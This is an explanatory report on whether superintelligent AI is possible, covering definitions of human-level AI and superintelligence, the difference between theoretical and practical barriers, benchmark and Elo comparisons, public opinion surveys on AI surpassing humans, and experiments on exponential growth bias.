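# Is superintelligent AI possible? Public intuitions, technical arguments and the step beyond human level

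## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. Researchers have argued since at least the 1960s over whether anyone could build one. The debate covers both whether anything prevents machines from surpassing people and why many people find the idea hard to believe or even to picture.

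Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot every working day. It drafts her letters in seconds but occasionally invents a tax rule. She concludes that it rearranges what people have already written, and that a machine that learned from people will never outthink them. Her brother-in-law, an engineer who builds such systems, has watched their test scores rise for ten years and sees no reason why they should stop at the human level. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They think diminishing returns or hard limits on computing may determine how far AI advances.

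The two of them disagree, but they may mean different things by "outthink." The word could mean winning at chess, doing the accountant's whole job, or understanding the tax code better than the people who wrote it.

### Human-level, superhuman, superintelligent

Human-level AI means AI that does virtually every cognitive task about as well as people who are skilled at that task. It would read heart traces about as well as cardiologists and translate about as well as translators. No single human brain would meet this standard, as the research group AI Impacts (2022) points out.

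Others set a lower bar, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems from 0% to 100% using psychologists' classification of human mental abilities. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. The median adult couldn't work as a contract lawyer, so a machine could meet their definition of AGI and still fall well short of human-level AI in the stricter sense.

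"Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for systems that greatly exceed people in only one or a few domains, such as the calculator and the protein-folding predictor. *AI as IA* (2025) applies the term "domain-specific" superintelligence to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and to AlphaZero, a later program for Go, chess and shogi. Calling such narrow systems superintelligent invites confusion. Without the word "general", "superhuman" refers to performance on a single task.

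The definition of superintelligence at the start of this section is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reserved the word for an intellect far ahead of people in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for exceptions. For example, a diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* shows an imaginary superintelligence ahead of people in 17 out of 20 domains.

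The idea is older than Bostrom's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Those activities include designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Recursive improvement is the broader term for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, which could begin well before any machine met Good's definition.

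Some newer definitions are much stricter. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition specifies 2010 technology because, given unlimited time and tools, the experts could build a superintelligence first and give it the problem. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoted in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, speaks of AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Taken literally, this would exclude a machine that failed to surpass humans in even one way. Other uses are looser. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* objects to executives who apply the word to AI in general. Whether Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is right that superintelligence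 "is arriving" depends heavily on which definition he has in mind, and Outlook India notes that there is no generally agreed technical threshold.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). A mind like a good engineer's, running a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem to it to move very slowly.

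A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Companies and academic fields are familiar examples of this arrangement on a modest scale. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses the American retailer Target to show that such groups can be slow to react. If someone steals chewing gum, the company reacts no faster than the one employee standing there, although it may have spent months working out what that employee should do.

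A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", in the way that humans are smarter than other animals. A chimpanzee could not work through a proof in algebra even with more time or the help of a larger troop.

The forms perform differently on the same job, such as finding one fact on the internet. *Superintelligence 5* estimates that a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would do only a bit better than one. It is unclear what multiplying quality by ten would mean. Bostrom thought that each form could in time lead to the others, but the distinction still matters for the accountant and the engineer. Someone who grants that human-level AI is possible has little reason to doubt that a faster computer or a second copy is possible, so the real doubt is about quality.

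### Barriers of principle and barriers of practice

A theoretical barrier is a limit set by logic, computability, computational complexity or physics, and no amount of effort or resources could remove it. For example, a perpetual motion machine is impossible because a device that worked for ever without a supply of energy would violate the conservation of energy.

A practical barrier is a limit set by the compute (computing power), energy, data, money, time or know-how available today, which effort could in principle remove. For example, nobody has flown to Mars because a crew would need air and food for many months, shelter from radiation and a way home, all at enormous cost. But no law of nature forbids the trip.

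Genewein and colleagues distinguish fundamental limits from practical obstacles, which they call "frictions". Their table of fundamental limits includes the speed of light and the halting problem, a proof that no general method can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop. The frictions include shortages of training data and the cost of larger machines. People often confuse the two. Someone who says that machines can never surpass us because data centres are short of electricity is treating a practical obstacle as a fundamental limit. An engineer who answers a question about cost by saying that physics permits it is also confusing them, since something can be physically possible and still too expensive to build.

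The line is not perfectly clean, as an example from AI Impacts shows. A waterfall with its water arranged exactly as it was at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it has just happened. But we may never be able to recreate it on purpose. Nobody could record where all the water was, and even a copy based on a fairly detailed description would soon diverge from the original. The barrier still counts as practical, because no physical law forbids the copy. The example also shows a limit of existence proofs, which are arguments that a thing is possible because an instance of it already exists. That instance may come without usable instructions for making another.

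### Three meanings of "hard to conceive"

When people say they cannot conceive of a machine more capable than any human, some mean that they do not believe it is possible, just as most people do not believe perpetual motion is possible.

Others mean that they cannot picture what a superintelligent machine would do all day, or how it would differ from a quick and well-read person. Being able to picture something is different from believing it is possible. Nobody can form a mental image of a thousand-sided polygon that differs from their image of one with 999 sides, yet geometers reason about both without trouble. Film audiences can vividly picture time travel without expecting it to become real.

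A third group sincerely believe it, but the belief does not affect their feelings or plans. They are like a householder on a flood plain who accepts the flood maps but has not bought insurance.

A pollster who asks whether superintelligence is possible will detect disbelief but may miss the other two. The three also respond to different things. Argument and evidence can in principle persuade someone who disbelieves, but a person who cannot picture a superintelligence may never be able to, and may still be right to believe that one is possible.

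One possible source of disbelief is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity that keeps doubling will become. A pound that doubles every day becomes £1,024 after ten days and more than £1 million after twenty. Someone with this bias could underestimate a steadily doubling technology without holding any view about minds or machines.

### Comparing machines with people

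The most common tool for comparing machines with people is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same tasks to a machine and a group of people, then compare their scores. The outcome depends heavily on which people they choose. A machine that scores 70% on a law exam might easily beat the general public but lose to every barrister who takes it. The human range is the span of performance on a task from a beginner or weak performer to the best human, and a headline claim of "better than humans" could refer to any point in that range.

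On some tasks, no agent can perform above that range. The task ceiling is the best performance any agent could achieve on a task. AI Impacts gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly. No machine, however intelligent, could beat a careful adult, though it could play faster or more cheaply. Benchmarks add their own ceiling, a score of 100%. Once the best people and the machine both score near the top, the scores cannot show how far apart their abilities are. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to measure general intelligence above the human level with any finite benchmark.

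Competitive games get round part of this, because a stronger opponent can always come along. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a score for players of a game in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected result between them:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises it to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76 and a 400-point lead to 0.91. Rearranging the formula gives E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400), so every 400 points added to d multiplies the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's by ten.

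On the German chess scale, which resembles Elo's, a beginner has about 500 points and a world champion about 2,800, so the human range is about 2,300 points wide. Across that range, the formula predicts that the beginner would score about one point in 560,000 games. This figure should not be taken literally, because weaker players have better chances than Elo's original model allowed. Ratings are also valid only within the pool of players that produced them, so a program that has played only other programs has no place on the human scale until programs and humans play each other.

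Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare AI with people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no definite meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine them. This is a fair objection to the idea of human-level AI, since any real system will be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and someone has to decide what counts as "about as well". The objection is weaker against superintelligence. If a machine beats the best person at every task on a list, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, and people can disagree only about which tasks belong on the list.

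*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a related objection. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by particular pressures, so there is no reason to treat it as the natural reference point for progress. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new skills instead. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with others, had earlier proposed a score that makes no reference to people. The score is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. This places intelligence on a continuum, but nobody can compute the score, so in practice AI is still measured against people.

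### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Surveys can establish what the public believes, and careful ones can find out why, but public opinion doesn't determine whether a machine is possible. Psychologists can also test whether people systematically misjudge machines or growth. If they do, that would help to explain the accountant's disbelief without refuting it, since people sometimes reach true conclusions through bad reasoning.

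Only a theoretical argument can show that superintelligence is impossible in principle, but refuting one proposed barrier does not rule out others. The historical record can show that the best human performance was not the limit on a particular task. One superhuman machine is enough to prove that, but even many such cases do not establish superhuman performance in general. Training experiments bear on the accountant's more specific claim that a system that learns from human examples cannot do better than those examples. Engineering and economic estimates deal with cost and dates. They matter most to anyone making plans, but they go out of date fastest.

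## What surveys show the public believes

When polls ask directly whether AI will ever surpass people, usually a fifth to a quarter of respondents say it never will, while more than half expect it to or think it already has. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. In October 2025, majorities of Americans called it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced for people to control.

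### Will machines surpass people?

In 2018 the polling company YouGov asked British adults how the intelligence of robots compares with that of humans. Of those surveyed, 21% thought robots were already more intelligent, 38% thought they would be eventually, and 20% thought they never would be. The last view was more common among older people, held by 26% of those over 55 and 12% of those aged 18 to 24.

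The 21% figure is surprising, because ChatGPT was still four years away and no machine at the time was close to human-level AI. Many respondents probably had something narrower in mind. When YouGov listed several technologies and asked which were robots, 61% of Britons counted driverless cars and automated vacuum cleaners, 49% counted voice assistants such as Alexa, and 22% counted self-checkouts and cash machines. Someone thinking of a machine that adds up a shopping basket faster than any cashier could sincerely answer that it has overtaken us, meaning only that it outperforms people at that one task.

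Twice a year since January 2021, YouGov has asked a sample of just over 1,000 American adults whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes the series as one of the few that can show trends, since most polls on AI are run only once. Respondents pick the statement they agree with most from a list, which is reproduced in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026). The first option is that "most robots" have already developed higher intelligence than humans, the second that robots will be able to in the future, and the third that they never will. Someone who thinks that one laboratory machine has already surpassed humans, but that most robots haven't, has no obvious choice except "none of these".

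A later question didn't mention robots. On 3 April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". The six answer options in *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023) drew 27%, 30%, 14%, 9%, 6% and 15%. If the options ran from very likely to not likely at all, followed by "it already is" and "not sure", then 57% thought it likely, 23% unlikely, and 6% thought it had already happened.

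When YouGov (2025) repeated the question with 1,132 adult citizens in March 2025, 13% answered that AI was already more intelligent than people. 25% thought it was very likely to become so, 22% somewhat likely and 24% unlikely, while 17% were not sure. The total who thought it had already happened or was likely changed little, from 63% in 2023 to 60%, but the share who thought it had already happened doubled.

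In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) at the British company Public First asked British adults when someone would first develop an AI "as smart as a human". They found that 47% thought it would happen by the end of the 2030s, apparently including the 20% who believed it already had. In Dupont and colleagues' American edition, the corresponding figures were 55% and 28%. The 47% and 55% totals were each within two points of the previous year's.

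The same respondents estimated when AI would be at least ten times as intelligent as a human. Fewer people thought this had already happened, and somewhat more thought it never would. Dupont and colleagues report that around half in both countries expected it by the 2040s, though their British summary gives 39%. It is hard to know how people interpreted the question, because nobody has established what ten times human intelligence would be.

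The word "smart" is also ambiguous. Half of the British respondents and more than 40% of the Americans thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. By that definition, a machine without emotions would not be as smart as a human even if it could do every cognitive task as well as a skilled person. So some of the people who think AI will never match us may mean that it will never have feelings, and may have no particular view about what it will be able to do.

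### One poll, two opposite majorities

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 American adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. One question was how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
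| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

At least 24% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and also likely that it would become too intellectually advanced to control. The groups holding these two views made up 61% and 63% of the same sample, so they must overlap by at least 61 + 63 − 100 = 24%.

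Strictly speaking, both could come true. People lose control of things less intelligent than they are, such as wildfires and computer viruses, and a large number of AI systems working at high speed might be uncontrollable even if none were cleverer than a person. The first two predictions fit together even more easily, because a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can might match people without surpassing them. But in the prediction about control, people lose control because of how intellectually advanced AI becomes. It seems unlikely that a quarter of the public had in mind machines that were uncontrollable but no more intelligent than people.

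A simpler explanation is that respondents rated each prediction separately and never had to choose between them. "Somewhat likely" also has no fixed meaning, so someone who gives two rival predictions a 40% chance each might reasonably call both somewhat likely. Only 22% called the first prediction very likely and only 25% the fourth, so it is possible that nobody called both very likely.

The published October results also have no "not sure" column, and the likely and unlikely shares add up to 100% for every prediction. When YouGov offered "not sure" in March, 17% chose it. In October, unsure respondents apparently had to choose between likely and unlikely, and some may have picked "somewhat likely" because it is a weak commitment.

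Pollsters also worry about acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one hears. All five predictions won majorities of similar size, although one was that AI would help to cure cancer and another that it would destroy humanity. An invented example shows how few acquiescent respondents could produce the puzzle. Suppose 24% of respondents call any prediction likely, 37% sincerely believe that AI will never surpass us, and 39% sincerely believe that it will escape our control. Then 24 + 37 = 61% call the first prediction likely and 24 + 39 = 63% call the fourth likely, exactly as in the poll. Sincere opinion would be almost evenly split, with less than 40% on each side.

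The first prediction was also easier to agree with because it joins two claims. One is that AI will continue to improve, which few people would dispute, and the other is that it could surpass human intelligence. A respondent who was sure of the first but had no clear view on the second could easily call the whole sentence likely.

A real change in opinion since the spring probably doesn't explain the October result. In the March poll, 24% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people. Even if everyone who was unsure had since joined them, the total would have been 41%, twenty points below the October figure.

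People's tendency to agree with survey statements (acquiescence) evidently has limits, at least when a statement is very stark. In a mid-2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) showed Americans five statements about AI without naming who had made them. Majorities agreed with four. Only 22% agreed with the fifth, a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that building a superintelligence would kill every human being, and 50% disagreed.

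Journalists could report either of two conflicting majorities from the October poll. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) opens by reporting that most Americans think AI will surpass "the ability of normal folks" and perhaps one day destroy us, but the first result it lists is that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

### Public and expert forecasts

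Survey questions that ask for a probability or a date leave less room for vague agreement. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a report on American opinion by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, draws on a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The survey defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each, which is a lower bar than human-level AI in the sense used here. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious, with medians of 50%, 70% and 73%.

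Experts at the time expected it to take longer. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers by Grace's method, they got a 50% chance by 2026, thirty-five years sooner. Toby Walsh found a smaller gap, with a median answer of 2061 among experts and 2039 among readers of a news article about AI.

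Some of this gap comes from the questions. The experts in Grace's survey had to consider machines that were better than all humans at all tasks, which is much harder than beating the median human at almost all of them. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that definitions explain the difference, partly because they got similar results in a 2017 pilot survey with another definition. The median respondent in the pilot gave a 44% chance of computers with the intelligence of "an average human being" by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. But that bar is also far below the experts'. Both surveys show that the public expects machines to reach average human performance soon, but not when it expects them to beat everyone.

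The 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked Americans for forecasts without defining the terms. The median forecasts were two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The matching five-year forecasts might mean that people expect AI to become superintelligent almost as soon as it reaches human level, but they might equally mean that many respondents thought the two terms meant roughly the same thing.

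Hobbyist forecasters can be just as inconsistent across questions. In December 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a general AI in August 2032. On other pages, they expected a weaker version in October 2026 and superintelligence about two years after that. Together, these forecasts imply that superintelligence would arrive roughly four years before general AI.

Experts have since moved towards the public. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, provided that science continued without disruption. The 2047 date is fourteen years earlier than the one from 2016. This doesn't prove that the public knew better, since many of its early dates may come from people who set a low bar. The Britons who thought in 2018 that robots had already surpassed people presumably did. Still,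 ordinary people have on average been less sceptical than specialists in these surveys.

### How people rate AI today

People's forecasts probably depend partly on how capable they think AI already is. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,604 American adult citizens between 29 May and 1 June 2026. Of these, 43% said AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than those of humans, 21% said they were about the same and 17% said they were better. Among adults under 45, 48% chose "about the same" or "better", compared with 31% of those 45 and older.

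Less than two months later, the share of respondents who thought AI was better at thinking had almost doubled. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports on 1,110 adult citizens polled from 16 to 20 July, of whom 33% thought AI was better, 29% thought it was worse and 25% saw no difference. The most likely reason for the change is that the July question was about "the average person", while the June question was about humans in general, so June respondents could have been thinking of someone like Einstein.

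YouGov also asked how AI's thinking compared with that of different people. The share who thought AI was better exceeded the share who thought it was worse by 45 points compared with the average toddler, 40 with an elementary school pupil and 27 with a high school student. The gap was much smaller for adults, at 4 points for the average person, 2 for a computer programmer and 1 for a college professor. Respondents favored the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson over AI by 4 points.

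Oddly, the average person and the professor did almost equally well. If most people placed AI in the middle of the adult human range, they should have rated it above the average person and below the professor. Perhaps some people think AI beats adults in general, while others think it beats hardly any of them. It may also be that few respondents have a detailed scale of human ability in mind.

Respondents' feelings about the person being compared with AI certainly affected their answers. Americans favoured AI over Democrats by 13 points and over Republicans by 15, but over the average person by only 4. Just over half thought AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and about as many thought it was better than Joe Biden.

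Opinions also vary with the kind of thinking involved. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than humans and 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33% and 28%, and for creativity 25% and 37%. In a poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 52% had little or no trust in AI to create original ideas, while 38% had a fair amount or a great deal. The accountant's belief that AI only rearranges what people have written is consistent with these doubts about creativity.

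People are harder to impress when the comparison is with professionals. By August 2025, YouGov had asked Americans to rate AI on ten tasks against people who do them for a living:

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% |
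| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% |

AI had a clear lead only in translation. Respondents also preferred the professionals by a wide margin on the four tasks missing from the table: visual art, news articles, TV scripts and customer service.

These ratings may partly reflect an older idea of computers. In 2024 only about a third of people in either country told Dupont and colleagues they could confidently explain how modern AI models work. Respondents tended to think AI was best at maths and worst at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues considered this almost the reverse of what chatbots were good and bad at then.

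Still, people have noticed some improvement. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the change went to "about as well". The share choosing "better" rose only for help with homework, from 26% to 29%. Americans seem to think AI is getting closer to human level but has not yet passed it.

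### Belief, worry and policy

Many polls about "advanced AI" measure worry or policy preferences, so they are poor evidence about what people believe to be possible. Someone can dread superintelligence while believing it is possible, or think it impossible and still want strict regulation because of deepfakes or lost jobs.

In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the median estimate was an 88% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2068, but only 31% of respondents supported developing it and 27% were opposed. About a third (34%) expected it to harm humanity on balance. In Public First's polls, 21% of British adults and 23% of Americans thought it a good idea to try to create a superintelligence, well below the shares who expected one. The AIMS survey found 63% support for a ban on general AI that is smarter than humans, but that figure doesn't show how many expected such AI to be built, because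 people can support banning something they don't expect to happen.

Alarm about AI also does not depend on thinking it very clever. In the *Economist* poll, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, apparently including many of the 43% who thought it reasoned worse than humans. Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, even though Americans rated its performance more highly than they had in 2023.

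Answers about extinction vary most of all:

- In March 2025, 37% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race.
- In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.
- In 2024, when Dupont and colleagues asked for a number, only 22% of Americans put the chance that a superintelligence would drive humans extinct within a century above 10%.

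Taken at face value, the surveys show that more people in October expected AI to destroy humanity than were concerned about it in March. Some people may expect this outcome without worrying about it. But an outcome that most people consider likely should have a probability well above 10%, so the second and third figures cannot both describe settled opinion unless it changed enormously between the two surveys. The October survey used separate ratings and had no "not sure" option, which probably explains most of the difference.

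### Is superintelligence hard to conceive?

The polls mostly suggest that the public doesn't find superintelligence hard to conceive, if that means hard to believe. In Britain in 2018, 20% of respondents thought it impossible or unlikely, as did 24% in the United States in March 2025. The 61% recorded in October 2025 is the exception, and the poll's wording explains a good part of it.

However, most of these questions were about machines "more intelligent than people", and many respondents would count a machine slightly better than an average adult. Public First's question about an AI ten times as intelligent as a human comes closer to superintelligence. Belief was weaker on that question, and according to the lower of the two British figures, only 39% expected such a machine by the end of the 2040s.

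Dupont and colleagues asked people to suppose that someone developed a superintelligence within thirty years, and to rate a list of possible consequences. In Britain, 70% thought people would use it to create new weapons, 38% thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation, and only 27% thought it likely to accelerate economic growth radically. In America, 40% expected it to seek to destroy civilisation and 30% expected the radical growth. Respondents could only rate consequences the researchers had listed, so this is weak evidence of how they picture superintelligence themselves. Still, it is striking that more people expected a machine far cleverer than any human to attack civilisation than to make the economy grow much faster. Films may have had some influence. One American woman cited *Terminator* when explaining in her own words why she favoured caution.

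Many people also accept that they cannot picture what AI will make possible. In the *Economist* poll, 65% of Americans agreed with a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will let people do things in ways "we cannot even imagine today". They believed in these changes without being able to picture them, as people do with a thousand-sided polygon.

Some people's beliefs about AI also seem to have little effect on the rest of their thinking. In 2024, 40% of Britons and 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build a superintelligence. Britons thought that AI might replace programmers, factory workers and customer service agents within twenty years, but they were less convinced about scientists and doctors, even though nearly half of them expected an AI as smart as a human well within that time. Some may have meant that patients would refuse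 to be treated by a machine, or that a doctor needs hands. Others may never have compared the two expectations.

When a survey asks people to choose from a fixed list of answers, even those who have never considered the question will pick one, and that answer may not last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed 1,241 Americans from early 2026 to the summer. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed, from 41.9% to 39.5%. But the correlation between each person's two answers about that impact was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Much of the change in individual answers cancelled out in the total. Opinions about superintelligence, which is more remote and less familiar, are unlikely to be steadier.

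Even when people answer consistently, their answers don't show their reasons. The accountant, who has caught her chatbot inventing tax rules, would tick the same box as someone who believes that only living things can think. Her brother-in-law, who has followed test scores for ten years, would give the same answer as the woman who had seen *Terminator*.

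## Experiments on why people misjudge machine capability

Psychologists and philosophers have suggested several reasons why people might underestimate what machines can do. People are poor at projecting anything that keeps doubling. Many think that some kinds of work require feelings, and some may change their view of what separates people from machines whenever machines improve. People may also judge AI by largely irrelevant examples from films or daily life. Experiments support some of these explanations, but the best experiments on growth were about pollution and a virus, so applying them to AI requires a further inference.

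### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria gave psychology students at Penn State University a pollution index for five successive years, with values of roughly 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The students then predicted by intuition what the index would be five years after the last figure. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000.

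People who continue such a series guess far too low. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the 1975 results with a formula. If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so the true yearly factor is e, or 2.72. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the factor people use is 1.22. Someone who started from 148 and applied that factor for five years would predict about 400, less than a fiftieth of the correct answer.

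Wagenaar and Sagaria tested other series but published no details, so critics and supporters have mostly discussed this one. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the experiment as flawed research that scientists have increasingly cited to explain the COVID-19 pandemic. A student might also reasonably have doubted that any real pollution index would grow 148-fold in five years.

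Still, other experiments support the finding. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, whether they pointed to a position on the graph or named a number. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that the error shrank when people saw the same process as a falling series. A report on crowding, for example, could give the land per person instead of the people per square kilometre.

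During the pandemic, researchers could compare people's guesses about growth with daily case counts. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes studies of Americans recruited in the second half of March 2020 through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first study, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and overall they understated the growth by 45.7%.

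These participants misjudged the shape of the curve. They didn't think the virus was rare, since they overestimated the early numbers. Conservatives made the mistake more than liberals did, which suggests it depended partly on what people had heard about the virus, not only on their arithmetic.

Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it either. In another pandemic experiment, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% to 91% of participants expected other people to underestimate the number of cases. The percentage depended on how the researchers described the growth. The participants then underestimated the number themselves.

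### From viruses to AI

Suppose some measure of AI performance doubles every four months. Someone with exponential growth bias notices the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every four months after that. The table compares the actual growth with this person's forecast, starting from 1.

| Time | Actual value | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 |
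| 2 years | 64 | 7 |
| 3 years | 512 | 10 |

The forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year, which a forecaster could easily attribute to a lucky breakthrough, and by a factor of 51 after three years.

Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner tested whether exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate AI. According to University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), they recruited several hundred Americans for two experiments and concluded that it does. They also found that participants rejected the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate themselves.

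The project began as a doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), which describes six studies. One asked people about tasks that computers had already completed, might have completed or had not yet completed. However, underestimating what AI can already do is weak evidence of exponential growth bias, because someone who doesn't know that a program has beaten professional poker players may understand exponential growth and simply have missed the news.

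To illustrate the bias, Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. The doubled penny would be worth about 184 quadrillion dollars. The university's article gives the figure as more than 184 billion, which is too low by a factor of a million.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers can call a forecast too low only if they know the true growth. Health authorities had counted the virus cases, but AI capability has no agreed unit, and researchers disagree about whether it is growing exponentially. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* blames low forecasts of AI progress on "exponential blindness", but it argues from examples and reports no experiment. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* instead fits an S-shaped curve to data from METR, a research group that measures AI by the length of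 the tasks it can complete, and concludes that growth has already passed its fastest point.

If that is right, a person who expects progress to slow down has understood the data better than one who extends the doubling. Even if it's wrong, expecting a slowdown is a different mistake from treating exponential growth as linear. Someone could correctly calculate 512 and still expect the electricity or the money to run out before growth gets that far.

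### Does explaining the growth change minds?

Lammers and colleagues ran two more studies to see whether they could correct the bias. In one, half the participants first read a short warning that the number of American patients was doubling every three days and that many people forget that the spread speeds up. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely than the other participants' estimates. They also supported social distancing more, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in fifty.

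In the other study, participants learned the current number of infections and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number fifteen days ahead. Over that time, infections would double five times, multiplying by 32. Half the participants estimated the final number directly, while the others worked towards it in five steps, one for each doubling. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher. This group also gave more support to distancing and a lockdown, and a statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates were part of the reason.

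Most earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their instructions worked because the virus was a personal threat and constantly in the news. Few people think about superintelligence that way, so similar instructions might have less effect. Wording could help a little. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* also found that people made smaller errors when given a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate.

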